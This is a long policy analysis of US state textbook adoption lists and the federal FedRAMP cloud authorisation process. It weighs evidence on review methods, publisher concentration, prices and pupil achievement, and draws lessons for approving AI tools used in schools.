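The number of adoption states has changed slowly. The counts up to 1985 come from Watt, and the 2004 count comes from the Fordham Institute. Later counts come from two articles in the newspaper Education Week, Robelen's *Texas' Clout Over Textbooks Could Shift With Market* (2010) and Gewertz's *States Ceding Power Over Classroom Materials* (2015), and from a table of state laws that the Education Commission of the States compiled in January 2022.

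| Year | Adoption states |
|---|---|
| 1895–97 | 18 |
| 1905–07 | 23 |
| 1915–17 | 24 |
| 1925–27 | 25 |
| 1950 | 24 |
| 1985 | 22 |
| 2004 | 21 |
| 2010 | 20 |
| 2015 | 19 |
| 2022 | 19 |

These totals don't show how much the lists themselves changed. In the 1920s most adoption states named a single book for each subject and grade, so one publisher got all of the state's sales for that subject and grade. By 1950, 16 of the 24 adoption states listed several titles for most subjects and let districts choose among them.

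### How a publisher got a book approved

The process began with a call for books. Under the Oregon Legislature's *1955 Chapter 337* (1955), the state superintendent sent a circular to the leading schoolbook publishers in February of every even-numbered year. The circular gave the names and addresses of the textbook commissioners, the time and place of their meeting, and the standard forms for a bid and a contract. Texas calls this call for books a proclamation. In 2010 the Texas board planned to settle its new social studies standards and then issue the proclamation. Publishers would then spend two years writing the books.

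By 2004, publishers often started from a combined list of everything California and Texas required. They then hired "development houses", firms whose writers were generally not experts in the subject. Other teams produced the exercises and illustrations. Publishers submitted the finished book to the state with charts that matched its contents to the state's standards.

The committees, which included many teachers, checked each book against the standards and made a recommendation. Publishers supplied many free samples, and their sales representatives courted committee members, sometimes with free trips and seminars.

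California had more layers of review than most states. *The Textbook Conundrum* (2001), a paper by the Center for Education Reform, which campaigns for school choice, lists among the stages an evaluation panel, a panel of volunteer scholars who checked accuracy, and a separate committee that checked how the book portrayed different social groups. An advisory commission then weighed their reports and made recommendations to the state board.

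Public hearings let campaigners press for changes to textbooks. For several decades Mel and Norma Gabler, a Texas couple, submitted long lists of objections to nearly every book up for approval in their state. Texas ignored many of the objections, but at the Gablers' urging it ordered one publisher to remove the New Deal from a timeline of American history. In California, religious, ethnic and other groups complained about a Houghton Mifflin history series, often contradicting one another, and the publisher made dozens of revisions before the board approved it in 1990.

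The state board made the final decision and could accept a book, reject it or demand changes, whatever its reviewers had advised. In 1995 the Texas board rejected the only high school environmental-science book that its committee had recommended, citing a bias against agriculture. A local school official said that pupils had an outdated book in the meantime (Diegmueller, 1995, *Texas Debates ‘Open Market’ For Textbooks*).

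An approved publisher signed a contract, posted a bond to guarantee delivery and kept stock in a depository, a warehouse that supplied the state's schools. Texas could also fine publishers for errors, but its fines in the autumn of 1998 came to only $60,000, while its textbook budget was nearly $500 million. Approved publishers still had to persuade individual districts to pick their books from the list. In California, a publisher that failed to get listed faced a long wait, because the state approved books on a six-year cycle.

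### Reviewing by checklist

A committee could not read everything it had to judge. James Loewen, who spent most of ten years reviewing twelve history textbooks for a book, found that they averaged 888 pages. Reading all twelve once at 40 pages an hour would take 266 hours, or more than six working weeks. The Fordham Institute found only one study of state rating criteria, from the early 1980s. It showed that reviewers had to apply about seventy criteria to each book, which comes to about 840 judgements for twelve books.

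Reviewers coped by checking things they could find quickly. They looked up topics in the index, requested computer searches for keywords from the state curriculum, and counted the men, women and members of ethnic groups in the pictures. They also applied readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is to read. Many leafed through a book and judged it by its layout and illustrations, a practice critics called the "flip test".

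A keyword search can confirm that a topic appears in a book, but not that the book explains it. Publishers therefore had a reason to include as many required terms as possible, but not to cover any of them at length. The reading researcher Dolores Durkin called the result "mentioning". For example, one textbook could meet a requirement to cover Aristotle with a sentence saying that he had studied the political organisation of 150 city states and put his conclusions in a book, even though it didn't tell pupils what he had concluded.

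Mentioning also made books longer. Stephen Driesler of the Association of American Publishers remarked that no one punishes a publisher for putting too much in a textbook. But a publisher that left out a topic could lose the California or Texas market. This is the clearest case of checklist compliance in the history of textbook lists, and it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with coverage as the measured task and explanation as the unmeasured one.

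The best-known inside account of a review is *Judging Books by Their Covers*, by the physicist Richard Feynman (1985). Feynman joined California's commission in 1964 and received 300 pounds of mathematics books. Other members had passed their copies to teachers and professors and averaged the ratings that came back. One book in a three-volume series had missed its deadline, so the publisher had sent a copy with blank pages. Six of the ten members had rated it anyway, and it scored higher than the other two volumes. Feynman was hostile to the process and wrote some twenty years later, and this was one book in one review. But the blank book's score looked like any other, which shows how averaging can hide the fact that nobody has looked at the product.

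A later California review included scholars to check accuracy, but it also missed many errors. A witness told the state's commission that one publisher's science book had 30 errors in 100 pages, and that the review panel had found three of them. In 2000 the board still approved six of the 15 sets of science materials submitted, including that publisher's. Commission members argued privately that the books already in use were so bad that any improvement justified approval.

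No adoption state asked publishers to show that their books worked. At a California hearing in 2001, several teachers praised a mathematics series from Saxon Publishers, a medium-sized firm, for its effect on their pupils. The chair of the curriculum commission interrupted to say that effectiveness and test scores were not among the criteria. A Florida law of 2000 barred districts and publishers from piloting a book in the 18 months before the state decided on it. Such a ban may stop publishers from using free trials to win favour, but it also prevents a state from learning how a product performs in a classroom.

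Checklists produced some of the changes that states wanted. California's "social content" rules of 1976 pushed publishers to remove racist and sexist stereotypes, which even the Fordham Institute calls an overdue effort. But complying with the rules then became a counting exercise. Editors at the publisher Holt rewrote a reading series until one volume had 146 female and 146 male characters. When the series came up for approval in Texas in 1980, feminist campaigners counted the animals too and found twice as many males as females.

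### How far Texas and California shaped everyone's books

California, Texas and Florida made up about 30% of the national textbook market in 1998. Their influence came from the fixed cost of developing a textbook series. Lee Wilson, who ran a publisher of special-education materials in San Antonio, told Robelen that a publisher could spend tens of millions of dollars developing materials for a big adoption and millions more promoting them. After spending that much, publishers used the same book as the "bones" of what they offered other states.

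Some direct evidence of this influence comes from a 1975 study by Crane, summarised by Watt, which found that publishers carried changes made for California into their national editions. In 1995 Gilbert Sewall, who ran a group that monitored textbooks, noted that the country's leading American history books were mostly ones that Texas had adopted in 1991. This is weaker evidence, because Texas may simply have chosen books that other states also liked.

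Others think the influence has been exaggerated. Jay Diskey of the publishers' association called it "a bit of an urban myth" and argued that companies increasingly tailored their books to each state. His members had an interest in saying so, but Sturm and Weiss had found in 1988 that geography books adopted in Texas in 1982 were not widely adopted elsewhere. They thought this was partly because geography was less controversial than history and had a small market. Watt concluded that most writing on the "Texas effect" offered little data.

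Diskey conceded that big states had once been able to get extra pages into national editions. According to the Bend Bulletin's *‘Adoption’ states*, many states had no standards of their own until a 1994 federal law required them to write some. After that, publishers had a reason to adapt their books for each state, but the adaptation could be limited. An Indiana official told Robelen that none of the mathematics books in a recent state review fully matched Indiana's standards.

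The big states probably shaped textbook content in major subjects nationally, most strongly before the late 1990s. This makes the effect of lists hard to measure, because if a Texas rule changed the books sold in Ohio, Ohio is a poor guide to what a market without lists would look like.

### Did approved lists create the big publishers?

In 2004, Pearson, McGraw-Hill, Reed Elsevier and Houghton Mifflin sold about 70% of school textbooks. Two decades earlier, schools could buy from many more independent firms. The Fordham Institute blames the adoption process for what it calls a cartel. Performance bonds, depositories and large numbers of free samples cost a small publisher nearly as much as a big one. Committees also came to expect workbooks, Spanish versions, software and other extras with every textbook. A small firm could go bankrupt if it spent millions on a series that wasn't approved,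 while a large one had income from other products.

The big publishers seemed to favor state adoption. The historian Diane Ravitch wrote in the introduction to the Fordham report that their trade association was lobbying to block any attempt to weaken or abandon it. This fits Leland's model, which predicts that established firms will support a rule that keeps rivals out. But publishers did not find the system easy to work under. In 1995 they generally regarded Texas as the hardest state to do business in, and they had been submitting fewer books there.

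The timing of the mergers weakens the claim. In the 1920s, 29 states already demanded bonds from publishers whose books they chose, and 19 required them to maintain depositories, yet dozens of independent houses survived for another half-century. The number of adoption states was also falling slightly when the mergers happened. Rules that had hardly changed cannot by themselves explain a sudden wave of mergers. The growing demand for extras fits the timing better, but districts without a state list wanted extras too.

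Some states without state lists also required bonds. Only 25 states had state adoption in the 1920s, so at least four of the 29 that required bonds must have let counties or districts choose the books.

Publishers also merged for reasons unrelated to schools. In 1998, the media company Viacom reduced its debts by selling Pearson most of Simon & Schuster's educational and professional publishing, including Prentice Hall, one of the best-known textbook names. Much of what Pearson bought was college and professional publishing, which no state textbook list covered. A few large firms also came to publish most college textbooks, although professors choose them individually.

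The best direct comparison of adoption states with other states is a 1987 study by Farr, Tulley and Rayford, which Watt describes. They surveyed 550 elementary school principals, half of them in adoption states, about their reading textbooks, and 303 replied. Schools in both groups used books of similar age, and the most popular titles were the same. The researchers concluded that a state could get good books without a state list.

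The study shows that buyers had similar choices everywhere, but it cannot show whether all of them would have had more choice without any lists. Schools that were free to buy from anyone bought from the same firms, which suggests that the lists did not cause concentration. But the same result would also be expected if the large adoption states had decided which firms survived, because a publisher that could not afford to compete in Texas and California might never have produced a series for Ohio to buy.

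The same survey gives clearer evidence on price. Schools in adoption states paid significantly less for the same reading materials. Entrenchment should eventually lead to higher prices, but most adoption states had contracts that tied a book's price to the lowest price charged elsewhere. Those contracts may have protected schools from some of the effects of having few suppliers. Critics quoted in 1934 complained that the contracts also led to cheaper paper and weaker bindings, and that publishers kept their best books out of a state rather than lower the price nationally.

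Opponents and supporters of state adoption have both complained about monopoly since soon after the lists began. An 1898 report by the Iowa State Teachers Association recorded the charge that Indiana's state textbook law had "created a book trust". Supporters of state adoption also complained of a textbook "trust", by which they meant companies whose agents interfered in local school elections and helped friendly superintendents get appointed. Large publishers could evidently benefit under either system.

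On balance, the lists raised the cost of entering the market and probably helped the largest firms stay on top, but they were only one of several causes of concentration. By 2010 Houghton Mifflin had bought Harcourt from Reed Elsevier and three companies dominated the market, although states had begun to give up some of their control.

### What happened when states loosened their lists

In 1995, Texas considered ending state adoption, and school districts were divided. An administrator in San Antonio, which had 60,000 pupils and its own review process, wanted the freedom to choose. The superintendent of Cleveland, a Texas district with 2,900 pupils, told Diegmueller that without it the district would have to hire a full-time reviewer. Caroline Cody, who taught educational leadership at the University of New Orleans, expected hurried local committees to choose companies and products they already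 knew. If she was right, abolishing a list could protect established firms as much as keeping one.

Many states loosened their textbook approval rules between 2011 and 2014. In 2011, Texas began letting districts spend state money on unlisted materials. California followed in 2012, and Florida allowed districts to set up their own reviews in 2013. Indiana ended state review in every subject but reading, and Arkansas abolished it. According to Gewertz, the recession had left states with less money to influence districts' choices, and many districts wanted more control. Diskey said state panels also could not keep up with how often publishers updated digital materials.

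Most districts kept using the lists. Florida officials knew of no district that had bypassed the state list completely. Long Beach, in California, considered a wider range of products but chose only listed ones. A small district in Utah preferred the state's list because it had no time to do its own reviews. An official at a major publisher said the changes had made little difference, because many districts still relied on state approval. These reports come from the first few years, but they support the suspicion that an advisory list can work much like a mandatory one.

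In Texas, more publishers took part in the state's reviews after 2011, and they submitted more products. The official who reported this credited the state's practice of publishing the share of its standards that each product covered, from 50% to 100%, so that districts learned more than whether a product had passed. The increase is evidence against the fear that vendors will ignore a list once buyers are free to ignore it. But the published figure measured only coverage, so a book could raise it by mentioning more topics.

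### Reviews that give reasons

A nonprofit called EdReports gives districts a reasoned report, rather than the percentage Texas gave them. Teams of teachers and other educators examine a full year's course materials and publish their findings free of charge. They first check whether the materials match college- and career-ready standards, then look at other aspects of quality, such as ease of use. EdReports rates each product's alignment with the standards as meeting, partially meeting or not meeting expectations. It published its first reviews in March 2015.

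EdReports measured its own effect in *The State of the Instructional Materials Market* (LaVenia 2019). The study combined 472 reviews with a national survey of teachers from the 2017–18 school year. For each year a review had been available, roughly 1% more teachers reported using a product that met expectations, and roughly 1% fewer reported using one that did not. The analysis adjusted for product age because newer products tended to have better ratings.

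The effect is small, and the reviews may not have caused it. LaVenia had one year of survey data, and so compared products with each other instead of following the same schools over time. EdReports may also have reviewed popular products first, and good products may have gained users for reasons unrelated to the reviews. LaVenia describes the finding only as a possible association.

Even if the reviews changed what schools bought, they may not have changed what publishers made. The better-rated products were newer. In 2018, products that met expectations were 2.9 years old on average, those that partially met them 3.8 years, and those that failed 6.0 years. But a product that was 2.9 years old had come out in about 2015, just as the first reviews appeared. A textbook takes about two years to write, so publishers had probably finished many of the better products before they could read a review.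 They were responding to the Common Core, a set of shared standards that most states had adopted in 2010 and 2011, and would have become better at matching it without the reviews.

Publishers also gained little from a good review in those years. Of the English materials that EdReports had reviewed, 49% met expectations, but only 15% of the English materials that teachers regularly used did. In mathematics the figures were 28% and 23%. An advisory list made no difference, but teachers in states with a mandatory list used fewer aligned materials than teachers elsewhere, possibly because long adoption cycles kept older books in classrooms. LaVenia's data cannot confirm that explanation.

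Some states have since built EdReports ratings into their own recommendations. According to APM Reports (2025), Rhode Island and Delaware require schools to use curricula with good EdReports reviews, and EdReports has become "one of the most powerful gatekeepers" in the market. EdReports' chief executive, Eric Hirsch, described the reviews as just a starting point.

Two RAND Corporation researchers are more optimistic about state action in *What Role Do States Play in Selecting K-12 Textbooks?*, published by NASBE, the national association of state education boards. They studied six states that joined a network in 2017 to promote better materials. In 2022–23, teachers in those states were significantly more likely than others to report that their district had adopted a product EdReports rated as aligned, and that they used one themselves. The six states' policies ranged from a mandate in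 Rhode Island to published reviews in Nebraska, and the states also offered teachers training and other support, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a list. It does suggest that a state can influence purchases without a mandate. But the researchers used EdReports ratings to define good materials, so their result cannot show that the materials themselves improved.

A requirement to buy well-rated products may also undo some of the benefit of detailed reviews, because the required rating becomes a threshold. It also makes errors in the reviews matter more. The blog Shanahan on Literacy advises schools to check each criticism independently, including whether the criterion behind it matters. It praises another reviewer, the Reading League, for printing publishers' replies beside its warnings, which lets districts see both sides of a dispute.

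### Texas ties money to approval again

Texas strengthened the state's role again in 2023 with House Bill 1605. Under the law, reviewers score products for quality against detailed rubrics and check that they cover the state's standards and suit the grade. The elected state board then votes on each product. Districts may still buy unlisted materials, but those that choose approved ones can receive up to $40 more per student each year. A district with 3,000 students could receive as much as $120,000 a year, which is a strong incentive to buy from the list even though it is advisory.

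The law also made the state a supplier. Texas now owns a set of free lessons called Bluebonnet Learning, and districts can receive up to $20 per student for printing approved state-owned materials. In November 2024 the board approved the elementary reading lessons by 8 votes to 7, after a long dispute over their use of Bible stories. Even with detailed rubrics, the final decision was still political. The state also has a conflict of interest that older textbook lists mostly avoided, because it now reviews commercial products that compete with its own free one. That competition could push publishers to make better books, or persuade smaller ones that Texas is no longer worth the cost of a review.

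## Whether approved textbooks taught pupils more

Texas pays districts extra to buy approved materials because it assumes pupils learn more from them than from what the districts would otherwise have bought. Five education researchers tested that assumption on an earlier Texas list in a study published in 2021. They compared 392 districts that bought a state-approved grade 8 social studies book with 206 that never bought one. They knew of no earlier study, in any subject, that had made this comparison.

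### The Texas comparison

Texas introduced new social studies standards in 2011 but did not publish a list of approved books for them until November 2014, so districts had no approved books to use for four school years. In autumn 2015, some districts began using an approved book from one of five publishers, while others continued without one. The standards and the content of the state test stayed the same throughout. The researchers expected scores to rise because publishers had written the books for those standards.

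The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. If average scores rise by 6 points in districts with the new books and by 5 points in districts without them, the estimated effect of the books is 1 point, because something else, perhaps an easier test, probably explains the 5 points that both groups gained. This works if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the books. To make that more plausible, the researchers adjusted for changes in each district's enrolment, poverty, ethnic mix and staffing, among other things.

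The estimated effect of buying an approved book was −0.020 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.127 to 0.088. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and the interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The spread here is between district averages, which is only 20% to 30% as wide as the spread between individual pupils. On the scale of individual pupils, the top of the interval is a gain of about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the exact middle of the state to roughly the 51st percentile. The researchers concluded that the approved books had no practically meaningful effect, and that even the top of the interval would be a very small return on the time and money spent on approval.

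The researchers also estimated the gap between the two groups year by year. This could show whether the adopting districts had already been improving faster before 2015, which would have made the comparison unfair, and whether a benefit appeared later, once teachers had got used to the new books. None of the yearly estimates differed significantly from zero, but they were much less precise than the main result. The estimate for the first year with the new books was 0.223, with an interval from −0.117 to 0.563, so this check could have missed a moderate difference.

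The study has other weaknesses. The researchers could classify only about half of the state's districts. Districts without an approved book were smaller, with about 2,400 pupils on average against 6,800, and had a much larger share of charter schools. The method removes the effect of lasting differences like these, but not of anything else that changed in one group when the books changed. Purchase records also don't show how much teachers used a book. And if the Texas list had pushed publishers to improve all their social studies books, approved or not, both groups would have gained and the method would have found no difference between them.

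Still, this is the best evidence available on what a state's approval adds, and it suggests that approval adds almost nothing to test scores.

### Do textbooks differ enough for a list to matter?

Approved textbooks might not teach pupils more because reviewers picked the wrong ones, or because a school's choice of textbook makes little difference. Researchers have studied the second possibility mostly in mathematics.

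Koedel, Li and colleagues, in *Mathematics Curriculum Effects on Student Achievement in California*, found that one textbook raised maths scores more than its main rivals. They could do the study only because a lawsuit over poor school conditions had led California to make schools report which books they used. They compared 1,878 schools that had adopted one of four popular books in 2008 or 2009, matching schools that were similar in size, pupils and past scores. In grade 3, schools using Houghton Mifflin's *California Math* scored 0.05 to 0.08 pupil-level standard deviations higher than schools using the other three. According to Education Next's *Big Bang for Just a Few Bucks*, a summary by two of the researchers, the lead was smaller and less certain in grade 4, and reached 0.10 in grade 5 by the fourth year.

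To check that the better book had not simply gone to better schools, the researchers compared results that the book should not have affected. Schools that adopted it had no significant lead in mathematics beforehand or in English afterwards.

A gain of 0.08 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The researchers argued that the gain was worthwhile because the books cost about the same, so a school could get it at almost no extra cost. But they could not explain why *California Math* worked better, and declined to guess. That is a problem for anyone building an approved list, because a reviewer can't write a criterion for a quality nobody has identified. The four books also competed in the same state adoption cycle, and a school could not have used a simple pass to decide which one to buy.

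The Texas Education Agency cites the California finding among the supporting research on *Instructional Materials Review and Approval*, the website for the state's current review process. The finding supports choosing books by their measured results, but it does not show that reviewers can identify the better book by reading it.

Blazar, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by the Book*, found much less difference between books. They studied grades 4 and 5 in more than 6,000 schools in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New Jersey, New Mexico and Washington between 2014 and 2017. They predicted each pupil's score from the previous year's scores and the pupil's background, then checked whether schools using a particular book did better than predicted. Outside California, they estimated that the true variation between books was zero. No book did consistently well or badly across states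 or years.

The researchers also tested whether reviewers' ratings predicted pupils' results. In some versions of the analysis, schools using books that EdReports rated highly gained an extra 0.02 standard deviations, but in others the advantage disappeared. Louisiana had given districts incentives to choose highly rated materials, and almost 60% of its sampled schools used one of them, Eureka Math. Across the six states, pupils using it gained no more than those using the most common alternative.

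### Why the two mathematics studies disagree

The studies' findings for California are closer than their conclusions suggest. For California alone, Blazar and colleagues estimated that the effects of different books had a standard deviation of 0.027. One of the best books would therefore beat an average one by about 0.054, close to the earlier finding. The disagreement is over whether such differences exist elsewhere. Books that did well in California did slightly worse than average in the other five states, although the correlation was weak.

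Part of the explanation may be that the books became more alike. The first study covered books from before the Common Core, while most schools in the second used books written or revised for those shared standards. In California, older editions varied more than newer ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The six-state study could also have missed small effects. Its researchers simulated a market in which one book was better than all the others. Their method usually detected a lead of 0.05 if the book had well over 5% of the market, but usually missed a lead of 0.03 or less.

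The California researchers may have made the opposite mistake. They first compared the four books in pairs, saw that one looked best, and then tested it against the other three in the same schools. A book that led by luck in the first step would probably also lead in the second. The winning book's lead lasted four years and appeared in three grades, which makes luck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

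Experiments have not settled the question. In one that began in 2006, researchers randomly assigned four mathematics programmes to 111 schools. Second-graders using Saxon Math, the series that teachers had praised at the California hearing, finished 0.17 standard deviations ahead of those using the weakest programme. But a quarter of the schools had already been using Saxon, and only 2.5% of the districts invited had agreed to take part. A study of Indiana schools placed Saxon among the less effective books. In another experiment, in Las Vegas, a book raised scores on a national test by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations but had no effect on scores on Nevada's own test. A book's apparent quality can therefore depend on which test researchers use.

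Teachers may also hide the differences between textbooks by using other materials alongside them. In the six-state survey, 93% of teachers used the official book in more than half of their lessons, but only 7% used nothing else. About a quarter regularly relied on material they had found online or written themselves. Many of these changes would make the books more alike in practice. Of the teachers with Eureka Math, 44% turned to other materials because the book was too hard for their pupils, while 31% of those with My Math, a rival book, did so because it was too easy. Teachers had received only about one day of training in their book that year.

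If this were the main explanation, achievement should differ more between books in schools that use them heavily. The 2019 report found no sign of that. The journal version, *Curriculum Reform in The Common Core Era* (2020), found greater variation among schools with more exposure to a book, but the differences were small. It concluded that a new textbook is unlikely to raise achievement on its own. Morgan Polikoff, who worked on both the California and the six-state studies, told Chalkbeat (2019) that the six-state study "throws some cold water" on the hope of large gains from swapping books.

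Later evidence from California suggests that materials help more when teachers get support. Polikoff, Beberman and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Policy for California Schools*, report that two state reading programmes raised achievement by combining extra money with training in evidence-based methods. They also describe an advisory list that gives districts little help. In 2025 the state approved 64 sets of mathematics materials, 11 years after its previous list. District leaders complained that their books had gone out of date in the meantime.

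States have found it easier to change what schools buy than what they teach. NASBE's *The Unrealized Promise of High-Quality Instructional Materials* reports that 98% of Tennessee's middle-school pupils have access to an English curriculum that counts as high quality. If teachers rewrite much of it, lessons will change less than purchases. This may be less of a problem with AI tools, because a tutoring chatbot often answers pupils with no teacher in between. A difference between two chatbots could therefore affect pupils more than a difference between two books.

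### Comparing states' test scores

Critics of state adoption often rely on a simpler comparison of states' test scores. The Fordham Institute pointed out that 11 of the 15 lowest-scoring states in fourth-grade mathematics in 2003 were adoption states, based on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that allows comparisons between states. Adoption states also made up 11 of the 15 lowest-scoring states in fourth-grade reading, and only two adoption states, Virginia and North Carolina, scored consistently well.

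This pattern doesn't show that the lists lowered scores. Many adoption states are in the South, where poverty and weak school systems could explain both why states wanted lists and why their pupils later scored badly.

Adoption states also differ greatly from one another. In fourth-grade mathematics in 2000, Texas scored 231 and Mississippi 211, a gap nearly as wide as the 23 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring states tested. Grouping these states together also assumes that their lists work in the same way. EdReports' *State Curriculum Lists Explained* warns against that assumption, because even lists called mandatory can affect districts' choices very differently.

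States that change their policy are more informative than states that never do. Arizona loosened its list from the late 1970s and had dropped it by the early 1990s, but it scored only 219 on the same test in 2000. One state without earlier scores for comparison proves little, but Arizona does show that abolishing a list does not guarantee good results. Scores can also change a lot while a list stays in place. *Is U.S. Schooling in a Liberal Politics Education Crisis?* (Carnoy, 2026) examines the debate over reported gains in Mississippi and Louisiana since 2013. Both states had approved textbooks for decades before the gains began, so having a list cannot by itself explain either the low scores or the improvement.

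The Fordham Institute accepted that textbook adoption was not the only cause of low scores, but argued that the states' record gave little support for the practice. Testing even that weaker claim requires an estimate of how the same states would have done without their lists, and state rankings cannot provide one.

### What happened to prices

Lower prices are the best-documented benefit of state adoption, although the evidence comes mainly from the 1987 survey of principals that Watt describes.

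The saving probably came from price limits in publishers' contracts, not from the reviews. At least 13 states without state adoption had such limits in the 1920s, and six open-territory states still controlled prices in 1987. The saving may also have shrunk since then. In more recent data from 19 states, publishers charge roughly the same price everywhere.

Large districts could still get better deals. Georgia required publishers to offer every school the same price, but between 1997 and 2002 Macmillan/McGraw-Hill gave DeKalb County, a district of 98,000 pupils, at least $1.7 million in free materials. Smaller and generally poorer districts paid full price for the same products. State officials were investigating the arrangement in 2004. A state that negotiates prices for listed AI tools could face the same problem if vendors offer their biggest customers free licences or training.

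### Average scores and rare harm

All these studies measure average learning, so they could miss a large benefit to a small number of pupils. If the Texas list had kept four of the 392 adopting districts from using a book bad enough to lower their scores by one district-level standard deviation, those districts' pupils would have benefited greatly. But the average effect would have risen by only about 0.01 standard deviations, which the researchers could not have distinguished from zero.

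Some harms would not show up in test scores. Textbook reviewers sometimes catch factual errors, such as a claim that the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Korea. Correcting one protects pupils from a false belief but will hardly change a state's results. A safety review of AI tools is similarly meant to prevent harms such as a chatbot encouraging a distressed child to self-harm or a leak of pupils' private records. A tool could cause either while raising test scores.

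The Texas result is therefore weak evidence against safety lists, but it does not support them either. Nobody has shown that textbook lists prevented much serious harm, and California's reviewers missed most of the errors in at least one science book.

A direct test would compare the number of serious incidents involving listed and unlisted tools, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose 500,000 pupils in a state use listed tools and another 500,000 use unlisted ones. If unlisted tools seriously harm one pupil in 100,000 each year and listing halves that risk, the state should expect five incidents a year among pupils using unlisted tools and two or three among those using listed ones. Chance alone would often produce a gap that size. The state would need about nine years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then vendors would have replaced every tool on the list.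 Ten such states could have an answer in about one year if they pooled their incident reports.

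## Government lists of approved security and voting technology

The federal lists of approved cloud services, encryption products and voting systems are a closer guide to what might happen with AI tools than state textbook lists, because software, unlike a textbook, keeps changing after it is approved. Records from these three lists show what a listing costs, how long vendors wait for one, and what happens when a listed product changes. They show much less about whether listing made the products safer.

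### How FedRAMP lists a cloud service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services, meaning software and computing power that agencies use over the internet. The White House's Office of Management and Budget created it in 2011 so that one review of a service could serve every agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. FedRAMP is a mandatory list because agencies must use it for their cloud services.

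For most of FedRAMP's history, a vendor usually began by finding an agency willing to sponsor it. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps that followed. The vendor wrote a security plan and hired an independent assessor, which tested the service and reported its weaknesses. The vendor then drew up a schedule for fixing them. The sponsoring agency read these documents, decided whether to accept the remaining risk, and passed them to FedRAMP's staff for a final review. The service appeared as authorised on the public list, the FedRAMP Marketplace, only after that review. Other agencies could reuse the documents, although each still had to decide whether to use the service.

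### What a listing costs

GAO sent questionnaires to 13 vendors, and eight estimated what they had spent on authorisation between 2020 and 2022. Their estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The $400,000 review that drove the hypothetical tutoring company out of the market is therefore near the bottom of this range.

The estimates are rough. One vendor's figure of $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. GAO warned that its sample could not represent vendors in general, but the sample does show that a small firm can face costs in the millions.

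Sponsoring agencies also had costs, which most estimated at between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. The highest estimate was $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs sponsored 27 services at about $380,000 each, or roughly $10 million in total. Every other agency could then reuse the results, which gave agencies a reason to wait for another to sponsor a service. Four vendors, two of them small businesses, told GAO they had struggled to find a sponsor, and that agencies wanted their services but not the cost of sponsoring them. A state that lets one school district's review count for all the others could have the same problem unless it pays the first district for the work.

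Better cost figures may not come soon. In 2024 GAO recommended that agencies track what they spend on sponsorship, and it still lists that recommendation as open. The law also requires FedRAMP to regularly review what assessors charge vendors, but FedRAMP cannot see the private contracts between them. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* explained this problem and proposed that both vendors and assessors report their prices. Companies objected that this information was proprietary, and some commenters warned that firms might falsify it. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) dropped the plan five weeks after it was published.

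### Why vendors waited so long

In its annual review, FedRAMP (2025) described the programme as "operating in crisis" in October 2024. Final authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A new vendor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP had planned to finish only 50 in the coming year. It had averaged under 50 a year for five years, according to an earlier FedRAMP post (2025).

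FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. It authorised 131 services under the old rules by the end of September 2025 and cut its final review to under 30 days. The market had changed little in a year, so most of the delay at that stage must have come from the list rather than a shortage of capable vendors.

The improvement was smaller than it looks. Many of the 131 were already in the queue, so the total partly reflects earlier years' work. Some of the speed came from a narrower review, because FedRAMP's board had told reviewers to make sure agencies had the information they needed instead of trying to eliminate all risk. GSA's estimate of a wait of about five weeks, reported in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), did not include the search for a sponsor or the assessor's tests.

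The share of the cost that the list caused is harder to estimate. Without FedRAMP, agencies would still have to check their suppliers' security, and vendors might face a separate review from each customer. In April 2023 the list had 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had authorised their use 1,478 times, or about five times per service. If each of those agencies would otherwise have demanded its own full review, FedRAMP saved many vendors money.

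Other costs clearly came from FedRAMP's rules. Vendors had to rewrite their security documents to fit its templates. Four told GAO they had to run some functions twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government. FedRAMP itself said its requirements had pushed vendors into building government-only versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was one of these versions. An AI list could have the same result if it froze a "school edition" of a chatbot, leaving pupils with an older and possibly less safe model than the public uses.

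By March 2026 the list had grown to 635 services. Testing for entrenchment would require knowing how many of the vendors are small, which the total does not show. Some small organisations have been on the list, including a University of Chicago research centre and the non-profit that matches medical graduates with hospital training posts, alongside very large firms such as Accenture.

### What happens when a listed service changes

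Under the old rules, a vendor needed approval before making a significant change to a listed service. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that approval took 4 to 12 months. A few overworked agency security teams did most of the reviews, and every other agency had to wait for them before using the new features.

FedRAMP has since started letting vendors notify agencies of a change instead of asking permission. This follows a 2024 policy from the Office of Management and Budget, which wanted vendors to release changes and fixes at their own pace. Agencies get fixes and new features sooner, but nobody outside the company has to check a change before agencies receive it. With AI, such a change might be a new model that behaves differently from the one the assessor tested. Notice alone would then help only agencies that can test the new model.

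### Did FedRAMP keep weak services out?

The best evidence that FedRAMP raises security standards is that vendors had to change their products to get approved. Eight of the vendors in GAO's sample, including all three small businesses, said they had made costly changes to meet the technical and process requirements, and two had to change how they encrypted data. Agencies also reported that many applicants were unprepared and had incomplete documents. Agencies may well be right to avoid a vendor that can't document its security, although its products may still be secure.

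A product could be listed even when its reviewers were not satisfied. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, even though reviewers reported in late 2024 that poor documentation had left them with a "lack of confidence" in judging its security. ProPublica also noted that vendors choose and pay their own assessors.

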